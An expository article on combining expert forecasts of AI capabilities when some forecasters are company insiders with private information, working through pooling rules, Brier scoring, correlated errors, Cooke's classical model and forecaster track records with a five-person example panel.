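# Combining expert forecasts of AI capabilities when some forecasters have inside information

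## The problem, with a worked example

Forecast aggregation means combining several people's predictions of the same event into one. People who follow artificial intelligence now use it to predict what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) recommends combining forecasts rather than trying to guess which forecaster is the most accurate, but adds that the choice of combination rule can largely determine how good the result is. That choice is unusually difficult for AI because some of the people most worth asking work at AI companies, where they may have seen systems that nobody outside has seen, and may gain or lose by what the public believes.

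### One question, five forecasters

Suppose an official must decide whether to start expensive preparations that make sense only if a certain AI capability is more likely than not to reach the public soon. To get a clear answer, the official asks whether a publicly available AI model will pass a stated test by a stated date, and five people reply.

| Forecaster | What the forecaster has seen | Probability of a pass |
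|---|---|---|
| A (outsider) | Public evidence | 0.20 |
| B (outsider) | Public evidence | 0.30 |
| C (outsider) | Public evidence | 0.30 |
| D (outsider) | Public evidence | 0.40 |
| E (insider) | Public evidence and an unreleased model | 0.80 |

Each number in the last column is a **point estimate**, a single figure given as a forecast. A date ("mid 2028") or a test score ("40% by December") can also be a point estimate. The official wants an **aggregate**, one number that stands for all five, and a **pooling rule** is the formula that produces it. The simplest pooling rule is the mean. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) uses the example of three climate experts who put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean of their estimates is 0.5. For the official's panel, the mean is (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.40.

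A, B, C and D work from **shared evidence**, information that everyone on the panel has seen, such as published test results. Their forecasts still differ because they interpret that evidence differently. In a real example from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. E also has **private information**, evidence that only one or a few forecasters have. Here it is the unreleased model's performance. An **insider** is someone who has such information through work at an AI company or close ties to one.

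A puzzle from Satopää and colleagues shows why it matters who has seen what. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip come up heads. Each correctly puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If both watched the same flip, the right aggregate is also 2/3. If they watched separate flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the right aggregate is 4/5. The forecasters report the same numbers in both cases, so no formula that uses only their reports can be right in both. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) calls an aggregator who must work from the experts' numbers alone "ignorant". The official is in that position with respect to E.

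### Measuring who deserves a hearing

The official can give some forecasters more influence than others. A **credibility weight** is the share of influence a forecast gets based on the forecaster's expected accuracy. If A has the best record among the outsiders, the official might give A a weight of 0.4 and B, C and D 0.2 each, which would lower the outsiders' aggregate from 0.30 to 0.28.

Weights of this kind need some measure of past accuracy. One is **calibration**, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.80, about 80% of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecast probability was 0.80 or higher, it rained only half the time. If E had a record like that, the official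 should treat E's 0.80 as closer to 0.50. But calibration isn't enough. In a place where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says 0.30 every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The **Brier score** also rewards forecasters for telling one case from another. It is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

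(*p* − *y*)²

A lower score is better. If the model passes the test, E scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and A scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. If it fails, they swap scores. Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores ran from 0 to 2. The one-term version used here runs from 0 to 1. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives this version for yes-or-no events.

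Brier worried that weather forecasters would game the scoring system instead of saying what they thought. A **proper scoring rule** is a reward for accuracy under which a forecaster with no other stake does best by reporting truthfully, and the Brier score is one. Suppose E believes the probability is 0.80. An honest report has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while a report of 1.00 has an expected score of 0.20, and lower is better. A rule that used the distance without squaring it would not be proper, because E would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.80 but only 0.20 for reporting 1.00.

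The words "no other stake" matter in that definition. A **stake** is what a forecaster gains or loses if the aggregate moves, apart from any reward for accuracy. E would have a stake if E owned shares in the company that built the unreleased model and their price rose when officials expected rapid progress. The Brier score penalizes small exaggerations very lightly. If E believes the probability is 0.70 but reports 0.80, the expected penalty for exaggerating is (0.80 − 0.70)², or 0.01.

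### Averaging or deferring

Is 0.40 a sensible answer for the official? It depends on what E's number is worth, and there are two clean cases.

Suppose E is honest, competent and knows everything the others know. The right combined forecast is then 0.80, because E has already taken the public evidence into account, and moving towards the outsiders' 0.30 would count that evidence twice. Dietrich and List call this pooling rule an "expert rule" or "dictatorship", since one person gets a weight of 1 and everybody else gets 0. The rule is correct here, although they would not normally want a group's opinion to depend on one member, and it does look unattractive as a general policy. E has to be competent and better informed than the outsiders, but not cleverer.

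If E's report carries no information, the official should set it aside and keep the outsiders' 0.30. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes a model in which an unreliable witness is like someone who flips a coin to decide what to report. An employee who would say 0.80 whatever the unreleased model could do is no more useful than that witness.

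So the mean is wrong in both cases. How wrong can be worked out with the Brier score, taking 0.80 as the right probability in one case and 0.30 in the other:

| Aggregate the official adopts | Expected Brier score if E is fully informed | Expected Brier score if E's report is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (ignore E) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 (average all five) | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 (defer to E) | 0.16 | 0.46 |

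Compared with ignoring E, taking the mean worsens the expected score by only 0.01 if E's report contains no information, and improves it by 0.09 if E is fully informed. But if E is fully informed, an official who averages still has a worse expected score, twice that of one who defers to E. Averaging also leads to a worse decision in that case. The programme makes sense only above 0.50, so at 0.40 the official does not go ahead with it, just as if E had never been asked.

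A more careful official would put a number on the doubt. Let *q* be the probability, once E has spoken, that E is fully informed and honest, and suppose that E's report is otherwise empty. The best aggregate is then

0.80*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*) = 0.30 + 0.50*q*

The mean of 0.40 matches *q* = 0.20. An official who trusts E more than that should use a higher forecast, and should start the programme once *q* passes 0.40. The basis for the mean's 0.20 seems hard to defend, because it is only that E is one of five people on the panel. If the official invites five more outsiders who have read the same public results and all say 0.30, the mean drops to 0.35, which matches *q* = 0.10, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model or about E.

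*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that the same fault appears in more general settings, where a weighted average can weight shared information correctly but give private information too little weight. On the official's panel, E would presumably have said about 0.30 without knowing about the unreleased model, so the private evidence raised E's forecast by about 0.50. It raised the mean by only 0.10. Giving E more weight only partly fixes this, because it also gives more weight to the public information behind E's forecast, and the official cannot separate the two. Averages work well when nearly all the information is shared, as in the paper's example of a crowd guessing the weight of an ox that everyone can see.

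### Skill is one problem, knowledge and motive another

Philosophers who study disagreement call people "epistemic peers" if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elkin and Pettigrew treat these as separate conditions, which is useful for analysing the panel. The four outsiders have the same evidence. If they are not peers, it is because they differ in skill, and the official has to decide how to weight them. Better weights can help, but any weighted average of the four lies between 0.20 and 0.40, so even perfect knowledge of their relative skill would not bring the official near 0.80.

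E raises the problem of how to use forecasters who differ in knowledge and motive. A record of past accuracy solves only part of it, because E may have an excellent record on questions where E had nothing to gain. Noticing that E's number is far from the rest doesn't help much either. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case in which a colleague named Harry denies over coffee that 2 + 2 = 4. The sensible response is to doubt Harry, since everyone at the table has all the evidence there is. E may have evidence the others lack, so an official who treated E like Harry would throw out the surprising answers that make an insider worth asking. But an official who never doubted a surprising answer would be easy to fool, because an insider with something to gain can give the same 0.80 as an insider with real news.

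In practice, the two kinds of difference occur together. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts of human-level AI, says that the leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of systems but also an incentive to hype them. It says that superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, are good at near-term questions, but that those in one 2022 survey lacked expertise in AI. Ranking the two groups on a single scale of credibility would hide each group's particular weakness.

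### Why AI makes both problems harder

Measuring a forecaster's skill takes many resolved questions, and AI forecasters have few. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field that grades its own predictions, lists 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A weather forecaster who makes one prediction a day gets that many results in ten weeks. Even if the 69 forecasts were independent, the hit rate of 48% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. A good forecaster and a mediocre one could easily look the same on a record of that size, and most individuals have much shorter records.

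AI also changes so quickly that forecasts go stale. 80,000 Hours report that the average forecast for human-level AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from 50 years away to five within four years. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months, according to a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If A answered the official's question in January and D answered it in April, part of the gap between 0.20 and 0.40 might be due to when they answered rather than to a difference in judgement.

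E may also have seen unreleased models. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). Axios has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Such a gap makes E's evidence more valuable, though the outsiders can't check it. It can also mislead E, because the official asked about a *public* model. The same Axios report, summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, describes a debate among staff over whether to keep future models for internal use only. If E has watched the unreleased model pass the test but doesn't know whether the company will release it in time, 0.80 may be too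 high even if E is perfectly honest.

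## Combining estimates from forecasters with the same evidence

A, B, C and D (leaving E aside for now) have read the same published test results but give probabilities between 0.20 and 0.40, and the official has to combine these into a single number. Averaging is the simplest method and usually a good one, but it corrects only one kind of mistake.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A forecaster's error is the gap between their forecast and the one an ideal reader would make from the same evidence. Some of the four outsiders' errors are individual. A may be too cautious after being too optimistic about another model, while D may give too much weight to one impressive demonstration. Errors like these point in different directions, so they tend to cancel in an average. Other errors are shared by the whole group. If all four rely on a company's published score and miss a footnote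 saying that the model had ten attempts at each question, their forecasts will all be too high, and so will the average.

Suppose each forecaster's error has variance *s*² and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation *r*. The mean of *n* forecasts then has an error variance of

*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The second term is the individual part, which shrinks as *n* grows. The first term, *rs*², is the common part, and extra forecasters do nothing to reduce it. Dividing *s*² by the whole expression gives the effective number of forecasters, meaning how many people with completely independent errors would produce an equally accurate mean:

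*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With four outsiders and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 4/2.8, or about 1.4. The typical error of their mean is only 16% smaller than that of a single outsider, whereas averaging four forecasters with independent errors would halve it. Adding five more such outsiders would raise the effective number to 1.6, and an unlimited supply would raise it to 1.7. Lowering the correlation to *r* = 0.3 would help more, raising the effective number for the original four to 2.1. So the official should look for people who work in different ways rather than just adding more forecasters. For example, one might extrapolate test scores and another might start from how often developers have hit such targets before.

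The panel's answers aren't enough to estimate *r*, the correlation between the forecasters' errors, because a common error moves all the forecasts together and adds nothing to the spread between them. Close agreement among people who have read the same things is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The four forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.08, and a textbook calculation that assumes independent errors would put the standard error of their mean at 0.04. But if *r* is 0.6, the spread reflects only 40% of the error variance, and the typical error of the mean is about 0.11.

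### Four pooling rules

Under the Brier score, the mean forecast's score always equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. For A to D, that variance is 0.005. If the model passes the test, the four outsiders score 0.495 on average and their mean scores 0.490. If it fails, the figures are 0.095 and 0.090. Averaging therefore always does better than picking one of them at random would on average, although by very little when they nearly agree. If the official knows which of the four is best, using that forecast alone may still do better.

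Three other rules are common. The median is the middle answer, or the mean of the middle two when the number of answers is even. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. The outsiders' odds are 0.25, 0.43, 0.43 and 0.67. Their geometric mean is 0.418, which corresponds to a probability of 0.29.

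| Pooling rule | A to D | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for the four outsiders. It matters when one forecaster's estimate is far from the rest, and the right rule then depends on why that estimate differs.

The mean makes sense when everybody has answered sincerely and the errors are of similar size. It uses every number in full, so one bad answer can distort it. If D misread the question and answered 0.95, the outsiders' mean would rise to 0.44 while their median stayed at 0.30. The median is the safer choice when the official suspects that a minority of answers are careless, confused or strategic. However, it ignores how far an answer is from the middle, so in the panel of five it would be 0.30 whether E answered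 0.31 or 0.99.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. It gives 0.33 for the full panel only because E's presence excludes A's 0.20 from the calculation and keeps D's 0.40 in. Any forecast above 0.40 from E would have the same effect. According to Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, there is also no principled way to decide how much to trim when the official has only one set of forecasts.

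The geometric mean of odds suits very small or very large probabilities. If one forecaster says 0.01 and another says 0.50, the arithmetic mean is 0.26, even though one of them thinks the event nearly impossible. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.09. If a published result then doubles everybody's odds, the geometric mean gives the same answer whether the forecasts are pooled before or after updating, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 0.41 if they are pooled first and 0.34 if they are updated first. Statisticians call a pooling method "externally Bayesian" if the order makes no difference, and *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists this property among the reasons for geometric averaging. However, a single forecast of 0 makes the aggregate 0, whatever the other forecasters think.

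None of the four rules gives the full panel a combined forecast above 0.40. Each estimates a central value, so in effect it treats E's disagreement as noise.

Extremising, or pushing the aggregate further from the starting probability, is justified when forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence, like the two who watched different coin flips. It would be a mistake for the outsiders' panel, because A to D share the same evidence, like the two who watched the same flip. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, warns of the same mistake with medical tests that tend to err together. If the official started at 0.50 and counted each outsider's forecast as a separate piece of evidence against a pass, the official would be counting the same published results four times. The aggregate would fall to 0.03, far below what anyone on the panel believes.

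### Bias, noise and information

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of averaging comes from cancelling noise in practice. They used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of people took part. The study used yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership within four months.

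Their model splits a forecaster's inaccuracy into three parts. It assumes that an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals in the world, *Z*\*, is above zero. Forecaster *k* works from a different sum, *Z*ₖ, which leaves out some relevant signals and includes some irrelevant ones. Bias is the difference between the average values of *Z*ₖ and *Z*\*. Information is the covariance between *Z*ₖ and *Z*\*, which measures how closely the forecaster's view follows the relevant signals. Noise is the variance of *Z*ₖ minus that covariance. The researchers estimated all three from forecasts and outcomes, then worked out which ones each pooling rule improved.

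For untrained people forecasting 30 days before the outcome, averaging improved the Brier score by about 0.05 overall. Lower noise improved it by about 0.07, while added bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02. The bias arises because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Noise can push a forecast of 0.95 down a long way but hardly up, so averages drift towards 0.5. Satopää and colleagues could remove nearly all of this drift by trimming, or by averaging on the probit scale, which has no end points, and converting back. The correction makes no difference at the middling probabilities on the official's panel, where the probit average is still 0.30 for the outsiders and 0.40 for all five.

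The results fit the formula for correlated errors. Raising the number of untrained forecasters from 5 to 75 improved the average only slightly, almost entirely by reducing noise, and did not reduce the pull towards 0.5. The study also tested extremising indirectly, using a more elaborate Bayesian rule that assumes some of the disagreement reflects separate evidence and usually pushes the aggregate away from 0.5. This rule did best overall, but when nearly all the forecasters came from the same team and had discussed the question together, it did worse than the probit average because it treated noise as information.

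They advise deliberately giving forecasters the same evidence if their forecasts will be averaged. They describe an electronics company that set up a team to collect relevant information from its departments, then asked every department to base its demand forecast on that common file. The official could do the same with public evidence on AI. A common file would remove differences that come only from what each forecaster has read, and it would add relevant base rates, which may reduce a shared bias. It would not correct an error in the file itself. The forecasting questions were also short-range and about world politics, so the size of the gains may not carry over to forecasts of AI several years ahead.

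### Weights based on past errors

If some outsiders are more skilled than others, weighting them equally wastes some of that skill. Bates and Granger proposed the classic alternative in 1969, which is to weight each forecaster in inverse proportion to the variance of their past errors. If A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and D's have one of 0.20, the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, so A gets a weight of 0.8 and D gets 0.2.

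That calculation assumes independent errors. With correlation *r*, the best weight for A is

(*s*_D² − *rs*_A*s*_D) / (*s*_A² + *s*_D² − 2*rs*_A*s*_D)

At *r* = 0.5, A's weight is exactly 1 and D's is 0. At *r* = 0.6, A's weight is 1.08 and D's is −0.08, and the aggregate is 0.18, lower than either forecast. This is odd but sound, because when A and D share an error and D is prone to more of it, the gap between their forecasts is some evidence of which way both are wrong. But acting on it would be risky for an official, because a small mistake in estimating *r* changes D's weight from positive to negative. Forecasters with the same evidence are likely to have highly correlated errors, so this instability is most serious for panels like A to D.

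Budescu and Chen's contribution-based weights instead depend on how much each forecaster improves the group's average. For every past question, the analyst scores the average with and without a given forecaster. The forecaster's contribution is the score without them minus the score with them. Suppose the model passes the official's test. The average of A to D is 0.30, which scores 0.490. Without D, the average would have been 0.267 and scored 0.538, so D's contribution is +0.048. Without A, it would have been 0.333 and scored 0.444, so A's contribution is −0.046. B and C contribute nothing, because removing either leaves the average at 0.30. The analyst repeats this over many questions, drops everyone whose average contribution is not positive, and weights the others in proportion to their average contributions.

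This method credits forecasters for being right when the rest of the group is wrong, which is useful when errors are correlated. A forecaster who copies the consensus may have a good Brier score but contributes nothing. However, each contribution is a small difference between two group scores, so one lucky question can dominate a short record, as D's would here.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known system of performance weights is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a 2019 review of the field, notes its many applications. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety and for volcanic hazards on Montserrat, and the World Health Organization used it to estimate how much disease comes from different foods, as *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes. *An In-Depth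 Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the procedure in detail.

The method begins with seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. The official might use ten test scores that an evaluation body will publish next month. Every forecaster gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each score. Cooke recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15.

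The next step is the calibration score. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins, and for a perfectly calibrated forecaster the true values should fall into them with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If *s*ₖ is the share of the *M* true values that fell into bin *k*, the mismatch is

2*M* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would, by chance, do at least as badly as the forecaster being scored. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means that bad luck is a poor explanation for the forecaster's results.

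A forecaster could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so forecasters also get an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a range somewhat wider than the span of everyone's answers and calculates the share of it, *r*ₖ, that each of the forecaster's bins covers. The score is Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ), averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles at 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while percentiles at 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2.

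The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, and divides the weight among the others in proportion to their products. The example below applies this method to the outsiders, with ten seed questions and a cut-off of 0.05. The results are invented, but the calibration scores follow from the formula.

| Forecaster | True values in each bin | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
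|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| D | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

D gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside D's 90% intervals, so D gets zero weight. The aggregate for the official's question is 0.37 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.26.

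Analysts often optimise the cut-off by trying every possible value, scoring each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeping the value whose combination scores highest. This frequently leaves one or two people with all the weight.

The method is built for continuous quantities such as test scores, but the outsiders gave probabilities for a yes-or-no question. Hanea and Nane say that a version for yes-or-no questions exists but has few applications, is missing from the standard software and needs many more seed questions. To use the method, the official would therefore have to ask for forecasts of the model's score and derive the chance of a pass from those.

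The calibration score is also crude. Hanea and Nane compare two experts whose answers to ten questions were identical except for four medians. One expert got those four medians exactly right but scored only 0.39, because an exact hit counts as falling in the lower bin. The other missed them and scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should read the scores only as rough levels. That advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a procedure that makes weights proportional to the exact scores.

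### Do Cooke's weights work on new questions?

In an early comparison across 45 studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that the comparison measured success by Cooke's own product of scores and used the same seed questions that had produced the weights, on which those weights ought to do well.

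The remedy is cross-validation, in which the analyst derives weights from some of the seed questions and tests them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies, deriving weights from every possible selection of 80% of the seed questions. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the exercise to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights did better in 42.

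On the held-out questions, performance-weighted forecasts beat equal-weighted ones because they were more informative, with narrower ranges. Their average calibration score was worse, at 0.43 against 0.54. This trade-off may suit an engineer who has to plan for a range of outcomes, but it is less clearly useful to an official who wants one probability. Hanea and Nane say that equal weights often do well for central estimates, and that unequal weights are worth using when the aim is to describe uncertainty.

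Cooke and colleagues also looked at single-number predictions. The plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.65 times that of the best performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times that of the median of an equal-weight combination of their full distributions. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining those. Using equal weights instead of performance weights made the typical error roughly 13% larger. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weighted distributions were both close to the true number, 200.

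Other researchers have found less support for performance weights. Colson and Cooke review these researchers' tests, several of which left out one seed question at a time. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the work to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, two experts put the chance of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the experts deserve equal weight. Removing one tail from the record makes the first expert look four times as good as the second. The reweighted forecast then gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32, compared with 0.50 under equal weights. Removing a head has the same effect in reverse.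 This is a fair objection to Clemen's method, but it weakens as more questions are held out at a time.

Researchers also disagree about how to score the forecasts. Lin and Huang used the Brier score to test Cooke's weights. Cooke objects that someone who gives every coin toss a probability of 0.5 gets the same Brier score whether the coin comes up heads 50 times in 100 or every time. That is true, but a forecaster who noticed the run of heads would get a much better score, so comparing the two forecasters would reveal the difference. The choice of score matters because Cooke's formula and the Brier score reward different things, and both large cross-validation studies, which Cooke co-wrote, use Cooke's formula to evaluate the weights.

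The best evidence that experts differ in more than luck comes from another test by Cooke and colleagues. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each "scrambled expert" was a random mix of real ones. If differences in performance were only luck, real panels should look like scrambled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels, when luck would produce two or three such studies. So skill, or at least a habit of giving ranges that are too narrow or wide enough, persists from one question to the next.

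But we can know that experts differ without knowing which ones to trust. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues derived weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their cross-validation supports the method in general and not any particular set of weights, but an official has to use a particular set.

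### How much record a weight needs

Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.02 in Brier score, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√*n*. For a gap of 0.02 to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the official needs

*n* = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384

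Even then, the measured gap would fall short of the threshold about half the time, and we would need about 785 questions for an 80% chance of passing it. With ten questions, B would come out ahead of A about 38% of the time. With 69, the number of graded predictions in the *State of AI Report*, B would still come out ahead about 20% of the time.

Measuring calibration takes even more data. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration takes 1,546 judgments. They consider ten seed questions too few to tell whether anyone is calibrated.

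These figures assume independent questions, but AI questions are often related. One strong new model can raise the scores on a dozen tests in the same month. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, works out how this affects Cooke's scores. The arithmetic resembles that for correlated forecasters, with questions in place of people. In three studies, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and growth, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates depend on how one models the links between questions. A similar ratio among AI questions would raise the figure of 384 to about 700. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of seed questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones. Related questions also make good forecasters look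 bad, because one surprise counts against them many times. In Calleo's simulations, Cooke's test failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%.

Short records help to explain the equal-weights puzzle, forecasters' name for the finding that a plain average often does as well as weights that ought to beat it. When forecasters have similar skill, the best weights improve only slightly on a plain average, and badly estimated weights can do much worse. For two forecasters with independent errors and variances of 1.0 and 1.2, equal weights give the average a variance of 0.550. The best possible weights, 0.55 and 0.45, reduce it to 0.545, less than 1% lower. If a short record leads the official to overestimate the difference in skill and give the better forecaster a weight of 0.7, the variance is 0.598, which is 9% higher than with equal weights. Giving the 0.7 to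 the worse forecaster makes it 23% higher.

Satopää and colleagues saw the same pattern in the tournament data. Among superforecasters, the differences between pooling rules were small and not statistically significant. Except shortly before the outcome, plain averaging did as well as methods that used everyone's past scores. Satopää and colleagues explain this by saying that the superforecasters had already used nearly all the available information, so most of their remaining disagreement was noise.

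Weights do help when forecasters differ widely in skill. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts and 20 seed questions, including one in which half the experts were badly calibrated. Cooke-style weights without an optimised cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With an optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts and most of the gain disappeared. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar pattern for groups of language models, where equal averaging is competitive when every model is strong and Cooke's weights do better when some are unreliable. A record of 10 or 20 questions may therefore be enough to identify someone like D in the Cooke example, whose ranges missed six times out of ten, but it is not enough to rank three competent people.

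For the official, the stakes of getting these weights right are low anyway. Suppose a long record justified weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on A, B, C and D. The aggregate would be

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.27

Data from hundreds of resolved questions would have changed the estimate from 0.30, the plain average, to 0.27. If 0.27 is exactly right, an official who used the plain average would have an expected Brier score 0.0009 worse and would make the same decision about the programme.

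## How insiders and outsiders have scored on AI progress

If people at AI companies have usually forecast AI progress more accurately than outsiders, the official has a reason to move towards E's 0.80 even without learning more about E. Several track records are relevant, but most compare outsiders with people who are only partly like E.

### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and other subjects to 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. Williams, in a post written with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

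By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
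| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, where lower is better. Both groups did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.50 every time.

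Across all 38 questions the experts' lead disappears, and superforecasters were almost as accurate as experts answering in their own field. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that experts expect more progress in their own field than generalists do, which makes their forecasts more accurate only if the field speeds up. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On both questions the experts were less accurate because they expected more progress than the superforecasters did, as they also had on AI.

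The tournament also included two simple baselines, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which makes simple rules hard to beat. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even it did not clearly beat the trend baseline.

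This evidence concerns expertise, which is only part of what E offers. The tournament chose its experts for their subject knowledge, not because they had seen unreleased models.

### Company staff on a forecasting panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, does include company employees. It began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and has surveyed its members regularly since mid-2025. Of the experts, 76 work in the AI industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

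In the first three rounds, the industry members forecast much like everyone else. The institute compared industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists in pairs on each question. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, and considers this close to what chance would produce. Chance alone would give about 20. The comparisons are not independent, because someone who expects fast progress on one question usually expects it on the next, so an excess of 12 is weak evidence of a real difference.

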